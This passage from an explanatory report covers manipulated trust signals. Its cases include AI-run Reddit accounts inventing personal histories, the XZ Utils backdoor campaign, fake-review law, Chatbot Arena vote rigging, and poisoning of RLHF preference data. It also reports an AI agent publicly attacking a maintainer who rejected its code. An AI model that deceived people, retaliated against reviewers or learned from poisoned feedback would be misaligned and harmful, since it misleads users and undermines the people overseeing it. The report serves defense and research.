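The software could also claim whatever personal experience suited its argument, an advantage over honest human commenters that the experiment did not measure separately. In *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), the forum's moderators reported finding accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor specializing in abuse, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. These claims are fabricated histories even though they appear in no account log. Readers had no record to check them against, and it would be intolerable for a forum to ask people to prove they had been raped.

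The accounts earned more than 10,000 karma. According to the draft, the forum's users never raised concerns that AI had written the comments. However, Reddit's automated spam filters eventually shadowbanned 21 of the 34 accounts, hiding their posts without telling the account owners, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. The other 13 were still active when the researchers told the moderators about the study.

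The moderators condemned the experiment because the researchers had manipulated people without their consent, profiled them, and broken the forum's rule against undisclosed AI. They said they would have refused permission. They also said the researchers had switched from the arguments their ethics commission had approved to personalized ones without consulting it again. OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, which put no users at risk. The researchers replied that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules, and that a person had checked every comment for harm.

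Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, who called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people would still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose without that trust. A real survivor who posts there may also now be disbelieved.

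The university issued the principal investigator a formal warning and promised stricter reviews, but called the risks minimal. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the researchers then decided not to publish and that Reddit had improved its automated detection.

### The patient contributor to XZ Utils

The Zurich accounts needed a few months, but someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years earning control of XZ Utils, compression software that many Linux systems include, before hiding a back door in it. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs the events.

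Jia Tan sent a harmless first improvement in October 2021 and then sent more. Lasse Collin, who maintained the software as an unpaid hobby, had accepted four by late April 2022, when someone called Jigar Kumar began complaining that Collin was too slow. In May, someone called Dennis Ens asked whether a related project still had a maintainer. Collin apologized and later mentioned long-term mental health problems. Ens replied that Collin should know his limits and suggested that he hand over one of his projects. By the end of June, Collin was describing Jia Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already".

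Jia Tan was adding changes directly by December 2022 and published a first release in March 2023. The back door came in February 2024, nearly 28 months after the first contribution. Andres Freund, a developer, discovered it a month later. By then another little-known account, Hans Jansen, had pressed Debian, a version of Linux, to adopt the compromised release, and several similar accounts had supported the request.

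Many of the complainers' email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. Russ Cox concludes that the complainers were probably fakes created to push Collin into giving Jia Tan more control. The security company Kaspersky also describes the episode as involving fictitious identities on its site Securelist. Nobody has publicly established who was behind them.

Jia Tan's history resembled a cultivated credit file, because the work in it was genuine and useful. Collin could have checked every contribution up to the promotion without finding a reason to refuse. The good record showed that Jia Tan could do the job, but not why Jia Tan wanted it. The complainers created a false impression that a community of users was losing patience. A handful of emails was enough, because so few people write to a small project that two or three can pass for a community.

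AI can now produce contributions much faster. TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* describes Kai Gritun, an AI agent whose GitHub account opened on February 1, 2026. Within two weeks it had proposed 103 changes to 95 projects. Maintainers accepted some of them, including in major projects, and the agent cited these when it emailed other maintainers to ask for paid work. There is no sign that it planned an attack like the one on XZ, and about one proposal per project is too few to earn control of any of them. But an attacker could run agents that each stay with a few projects. Building trust would still take two years, but the agents would do the work.

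Agents can also apply pressure. DiResta recounts that when Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the charting software matplotlib, rejected code from an agent called MJ Rathbun, the agent published a post that accused him of gatekeeping and called him insecure. Unlike Collin, who faced several critics who appeared to agree, Shambaugh faced only one.

### Laws against fake reviews

A US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule against fake reviews took effect on October 21, 2024. It prohibits reviews attributed to people who do not exist, including AI-generated reviews, and paying for reviews on the condition that they are positive or negative. It also bars some reviews by insiders who don't disclose their connection, and some ways of suppressing criticism. The law firm Benesch puts the maximum penalty at $53,088 per violation and notes that the rule also covers fake online engagement, such as bought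 followers.

The FTC took no public action under the rule for 14 months. On December 22, 2025, it sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*. Cases followed in 2026. In April the FTC accused TruHeight, which sells supplements that supposedly make children taller, of using reviews by its own employees and vendors and of offering customers free products or discounts for five-star reviews. The company also allegedly created fake social media profiles to post software-generated comments on its pages, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *It's a Tall Tale*. The settlement prohibits TruHeight from buying reviews on condition that they express a particular opinion.

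Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* reports that in May the Justice Department and Illinois sued Premium Home Service, seeking civil penalties under the rule, while Minnesota filed a similar suit. The largest settlement involving reviews came on November 24, when the clothing retailer Shein agreed to pay $100 million without admitting liability. D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*, explains that the allegations also covered shipping times and the origin of cotton, so the sum does not measure what misleading reviews cost.

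Action against the suppliers has been less consistent. In 2019 the FTC settled with the owner of Devumi, which had sold fake followers and views. In 2024 it banned Rytr, the maker of an AI writing assistant, from offering any service that generates reviews, because subscribers could use its tool to produce false ones. The agency set that order aside in December 2025. According to LexBlog, it concluded that the facts in its complaint did not show a violation and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. A business that posts invented reviews still breaks the rule, but the reversal makes similar cases against toolmakers less likely.

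Since April 2025, Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has banned fake reviews and reviews that conceal payment. It also requires sites that publish reviews to take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove them. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court. The American rule generally exempts sites that only host other people's reviews, so the British law gives marketplaces more reason to look for fakes.

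There is little evidence on whether either law has made fake reviews rarer. Under the American law, a seller who bought 100 fake reviews could owe $5.3 million, so even a 1% chance of paying in full would outweigh a gain of $50,000. But the actual chance may be far lower, especially for a small seller abroad. The researchers who watched Facebook groups for Amazon sellers found about 1,500 products with bought reviews, many times the number of companies that the FTC has publicly pursued under its rule. Platforms' counts of deleted reviews can't show whether fake reviews have become rarer, because the counts rise both when fakes multiply and when detection improves. Researchers could learn more by repeatedly counting the offers in the groups where sellers recruit reviewers and recording how much the sellers pay.

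### Start with verified purchases

A platform that sells products should first tie each rating to a transaction, so that buyers can rate only what they bought and every fake rating costs money. Sellers usually get around this with refunds. The reviewer buys the product at full price, posts a five-star rating, and gets the money back from the seller through a separate payment service that the marketplace cannot see.

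Suppose the product sells for $20, the marketplace takes $3, and making and delivering it costs $6. The seller receives $17, refunds $20 and spends $6, for a loss of $9. That is 45 times the $0.20 cost of a phone-verified account in the earlier example. But an ordinary sale earns the seller $11, so a fake review pays for itself if it attracts one extra customer. A seller who controls the buying account can spend less by ordering the product and mailing an empty box to a stranger, losing only the commission and the postage.

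A marketplace can see which buyers received refunds through its own system, but it should still count their ratings. If 90 buyers give a product 4.5 stars on average, and ten others return it as faulty and give it one star, the average is 4.15. Excluding those ten ratings would raise the average to 4.5 and hide the fault.

Many endorsements, such as GitHub stars, involve no purchase. Hao He and colleagues suggest that GitHub give more prominence to signs that people use a project. About 70% of the software packages linked to projects with fake-star campaigns had no other package depending on them. An attacker could publish dummy packages that depend on the promoted one, so GitHub would have to count only dependencies from projects that have users of their own.

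### Limit the transfer of accounts

An account's history is less valuable to a buyer if the platform does not let it pass to a new owner. A ban on sales is hard to enforce, since the seller can hand over the password. It also prohibits legitimate transfers, as when a shopkeeper retires or a tired volunteer passes on a project.

Platforms can instead offer an official transfer that keeps the old reviews visible but labels them with the date of the handover. Honest buyers of a business have a reason to use it if they can lose the account for an undeclared transfer. Others will still hide the sale, and some can do so legally by buying the company that owns the account, because the account holder then stays the same. Platforms can therefore ask businesses with accounts to report new owners.

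### Discount bursts and shared infrastructure

The next step is to give less weight to ratings that arrive together or come from accounts that share devices, addresses or payment cards. Platforms can do this better than outside researchers such as He and colleagues, who could not see internet addresses.

A patient buyer can stay below any fixed threshold. The researchers' test for a campaign required more than 50 stars in one month, so a project that bought 50 a month would never meet it and would have 600 after a year. Genuine attention also comes in bursts, such as when a newspaper mentions a product, and colleagues who recommend the same tool may share an office internet connection.

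Delaying suspicious endorsements is safer than deleting them. If GitHub waited 30 days before counting stars from new or closely linked accounts in the public total, most of the short-lived malware projects would be gone before their stars appeared. Legitimate new projects would also have to wait, but their stars would eventually count. Attackers could prepare projects a month ahead, but that would give moderators a month to find them.

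### Reset trust after a change

Some accounts change hands secretly, so a platform also has to watch for changes in behavior. A new phone alone means little, but a new phone, country, language and bank account in the same week suggest a new owner. The platform can then show ratings from before and after the change separately.

Suppose a seller with 400 ratings averaging 4.9 sells the account, and the new owner cheats 20 customers, who each give one star. The lifetime average falls only to 4.7, while the average since the sale is 1.0. The reset doesn't protect the first few victims, and it penalizes honest sellers who emigrate or start selling something new. Someone who buys an account and knows the rule can avoid the reset by logging in from the original seller's country and selling the same goods for a while.

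A reset would not have stopped Jia Tan, who behaved consistently until the attack. Where one trusted account can do serious damage, good standing alone should not authorize an important change. A second person, whom the first did not recruit, should also have to approve it. Small volunteer projects often have no such person. Collin was tired and working largely alone. Companies that rely on these projects could help by paying someone to share the work.

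### Allow appeals

All these measures will sometimes punish honest people, who can't object unless they know it has happened. Shadowbanning keeps attackers from learning that they have been caught, but a genuine user can also spend months writing comments that nobody sees. A platform can limit the harm by shadowbanning accounts only briefly while it investigates, then telling the user what it decided and roughly why.

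Attackers will appeal too, and a language model can easily write a thousand plausible complaints. Whoever handles an appeal should therefore look for evidence that is hard to make up, such as a delivery record the marketplace already holds, rather than judge how sincere the message sounds. Sellers may also challenge honest criticism to get it removed. False disputes can erase accurate records, as they did in credit washing, so a platform should leave a challenged review in place, marked as disputed, until a person has decided the case.

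## Human-preference data used to train and rank AI models

Distrusted ratings of AI answers are harder to ignore than distrusted product reviews, because developers use the ratings to train the models people talk to, and companies use rankings built from them to choose between models. Most of these ratings come from people who read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one.

### From a choice between two answers to a score

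The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every competitor a score. If A's score is *a* and B's is *b*, then

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*))

A has a 50% chance of being chosen when the scores are equal, 73% when its score is 1 higher and 88% when it is 2 higher. Software searches for the scores that make people's actual choices most likely.

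With only two models, the gap between their scores is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their wins. If A has won 60 matches and B 40, A leads by 0.41. Ten more votes for B cut the lead to 0.18, and another ten remove it. Leaderboards usually publish scores on a scale borrowed from chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. On that scale, the first ten extra votes for B cut A's lead from 70 points to 32.

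With more than two models, a vote can also change the rank of a model that wasn't in the match. Suppose B has beaten C in 60 matches out of 100, A has beaten C in 58 out of 100, and A and B have never met. B scores 0.41 above C and A scores 0.32 above C, so B ranks first. If five more people vote for C over B, B's lead over C falls to 0.29 and A moves into first place.

Developers use the same formula to train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They give pairs of answers to a reward model, software that scores answers, and adjust it until the answers people preferred tend to score higher. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

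The size of each adjustment depends on how surprising the rater's choice was. If the reward model gave an answer a 90% chance of being chosen and the rater chose it, the adjustment is proportional to 0.1. If the rater chose the other answer, it is proportional to 0.9. In this example, a false rating that contradicts what the reward model has learned therefore causes an adjustment nine times as large as an honest rating that confirms it. A false rating can also affect answers to prompts that the rater never saw, whereas a vote on a leaderboard changes only the scores.

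### Four sources and four faults

| Source | What the operator knows about each person | What a dishonest participant can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Paid annotators | Name, payment details and past work, though often only through a contractor | The data that a model learns from |
| Open voting sites | Little more than an internet address or a login | A model's public rank |
| Feedback buttons in products | An account and how its owner uses it | The model that every customer uses |
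| Public input into a model's rules | Whatever the organizers ask for | A rule that applies to many conversations |

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project sought public input on an AI model's rules by recruiting about 1,000 Americans to propose rules and vote on one another's proposals. If they had posted an open link instead, a small number of fake participants could have decided some of the rules. For example, if a rule needs 60% support and 1,000 genuine people split 550 to 450 in favor, 125 fake votes in favor are enough to pass it.

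Four problems can affect any of these sources. One person may run many accounts, which is a Sybil attack. An annotator may pass the work to a chatbot, so that a real person with a single account contributes no human judgement. Supporters of one company, each using their own account, may agree to vote for its model whatever it writes. Someone may also submit false ratings to change what a model learns, and may need only one account to do so. A personhood credential would stop only the Sybil attack.

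### Rigging a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, since renamed Arena, is the best-known site where the public ranks models. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes. Arena's *FAQ* says the site reveals the names after the vote, and only votes cast before the reveal count toward the rankings. This anonymity is an important defense because supporters of a model cannot favor it if they don't know which answer it wrote.

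Two studies from January 2025 found this defense weak. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) describes simple software trained to recognize a chosen model by its answers. With well-chosen prompts, it was right more than 95% of the time for most of the 22 models tested. The researchers then simulated an attacker who voted only when the software recognized the target. They added those votes to a copy of about 1.7 million real ones and cast none on the live site.

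| Change in the target's rank | False votes | Prompts the attacker has to submit |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker needs so many prompts because the site picks the models for each match and seldom picks any given one. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that also uses votes in matches between other models, which can change the target's rank indirectly. In an idealized simulation where the attacker always knew which models were answering, 20,000 votes raised the target by about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker only favored it in its own matches. The targets started in the lower part of the ranking, at about 92nd place on average. In a more realistic simulation with 25 models, two versions of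 the method raised the target by averages of five and three places.

The first team estimated that an attack would cost about $440 on a site with no defenses, nearly all of it for building the recognition software. They calculated the cost on a defended site as

cost = (accounts × price of an account) + (actions × price of an action) + recognition software

At the prices given in earlier sections, some defenses add little to the cost of an attack. Suppose the site requires a phone-verified account, which costs an attacker $0.20, and limits each account to 100 prompts. The attacker would need 450 accounts, costing $90, to submit the 45,000 prompts needed to move a model from second place to first. A CAPTCHA on every prompt would add $45 at the 2010 price of a dollar per thousand. Together, the two defenses would raise the cost of the attack from $440 to $575, which is trivial for a company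 whose model would gain first place.

Ignoring votes on previously used prompts looks like a much stronger defense. The researchers estimated that preparing the software for each new prompt would cost about $2.20, or $99,000 for 45,000 prompts. But Min and colleagues found that their own software still worked on prompts it had not seen in training, so the real cost may be far lower. A company promoting its own model also has an easier task, because it knows more about how that model writes.

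Both teams tested ways to spot dishonest voters. The first team compared each voter's choices with those of ordinary visitors. This exposed attackers who voted at random in matches that didn't involve their target, but missed those who followed the public ranking in such matches. Publishing slightly altered scores would help expose these attackers, but would also mislead honest readers. Min and colleagues tried discarding votes for a model that was unlikely to win, based on the existing scores. Even with a strict limit, their attacker gained six or seven places. Such a filter also distorts honest results. If A really beats B 75% of the time, a filter that rejects any win with less than a 30% chance discards every honest vote for B, and A appears unbeatable.

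When the first study appeared, the site already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote and some detection of malicious users, and it was adding logins and another CAPTCHA. Its operators knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking, but an attacker who voted like an ordinary visitor would be hard to notice.

According to the FAQ, visitors may submit as many prompts and votes as they like. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the policy in force since April 2026, requires a model to have at least 1,000 votes before it joins the leaderboard but sets no minimum number of voters. New models are the most exposed because, as with new products, each false vote counts for more when there are few real ones. If a model has won half of its 1,000 matches against equally strong opponents, adding 100 false wins would raise its score by about 32 points. After 20,000 matches,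 they would raise it by less than 2.

A company can also gain an advantage without false votes. Cohere, which also develops AI models, analyzed two million LMArena matches from January 2024 to April 2025 and concluded that private testing and more frequent appearances gave some companies' models an unfair edge. LMArena disputed the findings in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* and said it shows the best models more often, regardless of which company made them.

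Private testing can inflate a score through luck alone. If a company tests ten equally good versions of a model, and chance typically moves each score by 10 points, the highest-scoring one will be about 15 points too high on average. Under Arena's policy, companies can still test several versions before release, but Arena marks a score from those tests as preliminary until the released model has collected enough new votes. The new votes remove the effect of luck, but the company still benefits from having learned what the site's visitors like.

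### How many votes a lead rests on

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the fewest votes whose removal would change which model ranked first. In one collection of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, removing two was enough. In both votes, a visitor had preferred a model ranked 43rd or 45th to the second-place model, which would have ranked first without those two losses.

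*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) reports that reversing three votes or adding nine would also change the leader in this collection. The researchers searched for the most influential changes; random changes hardly affected the ranking. A visitor has to vote on whichever models the site supplies, so an attacker couldn't necessarily take first place with nine votes.

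These results do establish that the top two models were almost tied, so their order on the site meant very little. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also tried a stricter test, under which one model overtakes another only if the margins of error around their scores don't overlap. Overtaking then required about 13 times as many changed votes on average. Listing close models as tied therefore makes manipulation harder and the ranking more accurate.

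The ranking from MT-bench, which uses expert judges and 80 carefully designed questions, was much more robust. Changing the top-ranked model required removing 92 of 3,355 judgements, or 2.7%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the experts and the questions explain the difference. But MT-bench compared only six models, and wider gaps between them could also explain it.

### Annotators who pass the work to AI

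Companies and researchers often hire annotators through crowdsourcing sites, where strangers do small tasks for pay. In 2023, one research team estimated that 30% to 40% of crowd workers used language models for writing tasks. In a 2025 study, 34% of participants on Prolific said they had used one to answer open-ended questions. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites both figures and adds a survey of 155 researchers, conducted from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed AI-generated ones.

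The newer figure counts researchers, not workers, so it cannot show whether AI use has grown since 2023. It probably understates how many of these researchers received AI-written answers, because 60% of those with more than five years' experience had noticed some. Nine of the 155 researchers admitted using AI to help fill in the survey.

None of these figures measures how often annotators ask a chatbot which of two answers is better. That practice would be harder to detect. The clues the 44 researchers mentioned most often were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast work, with 28 mentioning each. A choice between two answers contains no writing to examine, and an annotator who consults a chatbot can wait a minute before clicking.

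The damage depends on how the chatbot's choices differ from people's. Suppose people are evenly divided between long and short answers, and a popular chatbot picks the long one 80% of the time. If 30% of annotators submit the chatbot's choices, the data will favor long answers 59% of the time, and a model trained on it will become wordier than people want. Adding more annotators won't correct this if the same share of them use the chatbot.

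Most researchers who found AI-written answers had expected some, but their precautions were weak. The most common was a warning not to use AI, which may give the idea to people who hadn't thought of it. Of these researchers, 57% removed some of the AI-written answers, while 14% left some in the data without marking them. A team that later trains a model on that data can't tell which answers AI wrote.

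### Corrupting what a model learns

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether thousands of honest users would outweigh one malicious user. Their simulated attacker could only write prompts and approve or disapprove of the answers, as any customer can. They mixed the attacker's ratings with ordinary ones and trained small models, with about 7 billion parameters, on the combined data.

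In one test, 200 of 2,000 ratings promoted a false claim about an animal that doesn't exist. The model chose the false claim in 5% of multiple-choice questions before training and in 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. In another test, the attacker promoted false financial news. The model chose the false news 34% of the time before the attack and 73% of the time after training with 100 corrupted ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones.

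The attack worked less well when the model wrote its own answers, as it does in normal use. It wrote insecure code in 60% of its solutions after training on 2,000 ratings, a tenth of them corrupted. But it didn't repeat invented facts until the attacker supplied about 5,000 of 10,000 ratings, and then only in 16% of answers. With a different training method, the effect was much smaller even on multiple-choice questions. The experiments give more reason to worry about attackers reinforcing flaws a model already partly has than about them teaching it entirely new false claims. They didn't include the filters that a commercial developer might apply to feedback.

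Other studies suggest that small shares of corrupted data can matter when the attacker has more control over it. *SAFER* (2025) cites 2024 research in which 0.5% of corrupted preference data planted hidden harmful behavior in a model, and other work in which reversing 0.3% of the labels was enough to manipulate one. Those shares equal 500 and 300 comparisons in a training set of 100,000.

It is less certain whether the share or the number of corrupted ratings matters more. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes a benchmark, PoisonBench, in which the effect of an attack was log-linear in the share of corrupted ratings. Hillel and colleagues found that an attack's success depended mainly on the number of corrupted ratings, and that adding honest ratings did little to reduce it. If they are right, a large company's volume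 of feedback protects it much less than one would expect.

### Checking annotators before and during the work

An operator who hires annotators can start with an advantage over an open voting site because it has to pay them. It can require proof of identity, allow each bank account to receive pay for only one annotator, and watch each applicant do a short sample of the work on a live call. Since people sell and rent approved accounts, it should repeat the call at random times to check that the same person appears.

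Such checks may cost less than doing without them. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of how people and models interpret the word "they", had to discard the work of 23 of the 41 crowd workers it paid, which raised the cost of 100 usable answers from $40.98 to $93.33. Local students cost $68.75 per 100 answers and were more accurate than the crowd workers who called themselves experts in English (80.8% to 68.5%), though the student sample was too small to establish a real difference. Vetting that kept out all 23 would have saved money at any price below about $52 per 100 answers.

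During the work, the operator can plant items with known answers among the ordinary ones. Suppose each annotator sees 20 planted items over a week, and careful annotators get 95% right. If the operator requires 15 correct answers, almost every careful annotator will pass, but someone who clicks at random will pass only 2% of the time. Each planted item should have a factually correct answer, as when one reply in a pair gets a sum wrong. An item about tone or politeness would test whether annotators share the operator's taste.

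Planted items catch careless people much better than they catch chatbots, because a chatbot can also spot a wrong sum. A live session is a better test for AI use, because the operator can ask annotators to explain choices they made the day before. Nine of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI use said workers had told them about it. Letting annotators mark an answer as AI-assisted without losing pay also helps, because it gives them less reason to hide AI use and lets the operator leave those answers out.

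### Agreement, and the people it leaves out

Operators often judge ratings by how well annotators agree, but some agreement happens by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators agree on 74% of items. If each picks the left answer half the time, they would agree on 50% by chance, and kappa is 0.48. If each picks the left answer 80% of the time, they would agree on 68% by chance, and kappa is 0.19. In the second case, they may have a habit of clicking on the left. A kappa close to 1 on questions of taste is also suspicious, because two people who consult the same chatbot will agree on nearly everything.

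Removing annotators who often differ from the majority can raise agreement, but it can also remove a real minority preference. Suppose 1,000 people compare blunt and gentle ways of giving bad medical news, and 850 of them choose the blunt version 90% of the time. The other 150 come from a community that considers bluntness about illness cruel, and they choose it 20% of the time. Overall, people choose the blunt version in 79.5% of comparisons.

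A filter that removes anyone who agrees with the majority on fewer than 60% of items will remove essentially all of the 150. The blunt version's share then rises to 90%, and the chance that two randomly chosen annotators agree rises from 67% to 82%. The data has improved by the operator's own measure, but a model trained on it will be blunt with patients who would find this cruel. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) lists systematic differences between annotators, difficult tasks and a shortage of experts among the ordinary causes of noise in preference data. An agreement filter can flag any of these as bad work.

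An operator can separate unusual taste from carelessness by showing each annotator some pairs again a week later, with the order of the answers swapped. Someone who clicks at random will repeat their earlier choice half the time, while someone with a real preference will repeat it more often. A coordinated group will also be consistent, so the operator has to find it through link analysis rather than through its members' preferences.

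Once the operator establishes that a disagreement is genuine, it can keep the two groups' ratings separate, because averaging them would hide the disagreement. It might then train the model to ask patients how they want to hear the news.

### Limits, records and a trusted sample

No check catches everyone, so the operator should also limit how much any person or linked group can contribute. Suppose a group submits 2,500 of 50,000 ratings, all for A, and the other ratings are evenly split. A then receives 52.5% of the ratings. If the operator reduces the group's total weight to that of 500 ratings, A's share falls to 50.5%.

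For training data, the limit should be a fixed number of ratings on any one subject rather than a percentage. A 1% limit allows one group 100 ratings in a dataset of 10,000, but 10,000 ratings in a dataset of a million. If the number of corrupted ratings matters more than their share, as Hillel and colleagues found, a percentage limit becomes weaker as the dataset grows. A fixed limit protects the developer whether the number or the share matters more, but it also restricts a doctor who sends many useful corrections about one disease.

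Each rating needs a record of its origin, which should include a code for the annotator, the contractor, the date, the model versions, the order in which the answers appeared and any declared use of AI. If a contractor later turns out to have sold accounts, the developer can find and remove every rating that came through it. Removing ratings does not undo their effect on a model already trained on them, so the developer also needs a copy of the model from before each new batch. Using codes instead of names protects annotators if a separate team holds the key that matches them.

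Finally, the operator should collect a smaller set of ratings from people it has verified in person and keep those ratings out of training. Suppose an open site's visitors prefer A to B in 58% of matches, but 1,000 trusted ratings of the same pairs show an even split. The trusted figure has a margin of error of about three points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Fraud could explain it, but the trusted annotators may also have different tastes from the site's visitors. The operator should investigate if the gap opens within a week of a model's release, whereas a gap that has been steady for a year probably reflects taste.

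To check training data, the developer can train one copy of a model with a new batch of feedback and another without it, then compare their answers on the subjects that the batch mentions most. General tests are not enough, because in the experiments by Hillel and colleagues, scores on a broad test of knowledge hardly changed while the models were learning false claims.

### When AI supplies the ratings

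Developers also use AI models as judges, usually with written instructions about what makes an answer good. This removes the problem of fake participants, since nobody can sign up as an extra judge. But repeated ratings from one judge are not independent. If their correlation is 0.8, they are worth no more than 1.25 independent ratings, however many times the developer runs the judge.

AI judges don't reliably make rankings more robust. In one set of Chatbot Arena matches judged by an AI, Huang and colleagues could change the top-ranked model by removing nine of 49,938 ratings, compared with two of 57,477 ratings from human voters. On MT-bench, the AI ratings were less robust than the expert ratings. Removing 1.7% of the AI ratings changed the leader, compared with 2.7% of the expert ratings.

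An attacker who can't add voters can still write answers that appeal to the AI judge, and Huang and colleagues cite studies in which researchers did this systematically. False ratings may also influence the judge if its developer trained it on human preferences that someone had corrupted. Public input into the judge's rules also becomes a more valuable target, because one sentence in its instructions can affect millions of ratings. The 125 fake participants who could pass a rule in the earlier example would then have more influence than thousands of fake voters on a leaderboard.

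The developer therefore still needs human ratings to check the judge, and has to compare the judge's choices with the human ones separately for each group of raters. A judge that matches 82% of human choices overall may match 90% of those made by a group that supplies 85% of the sample, but only 37% of everyone else's.
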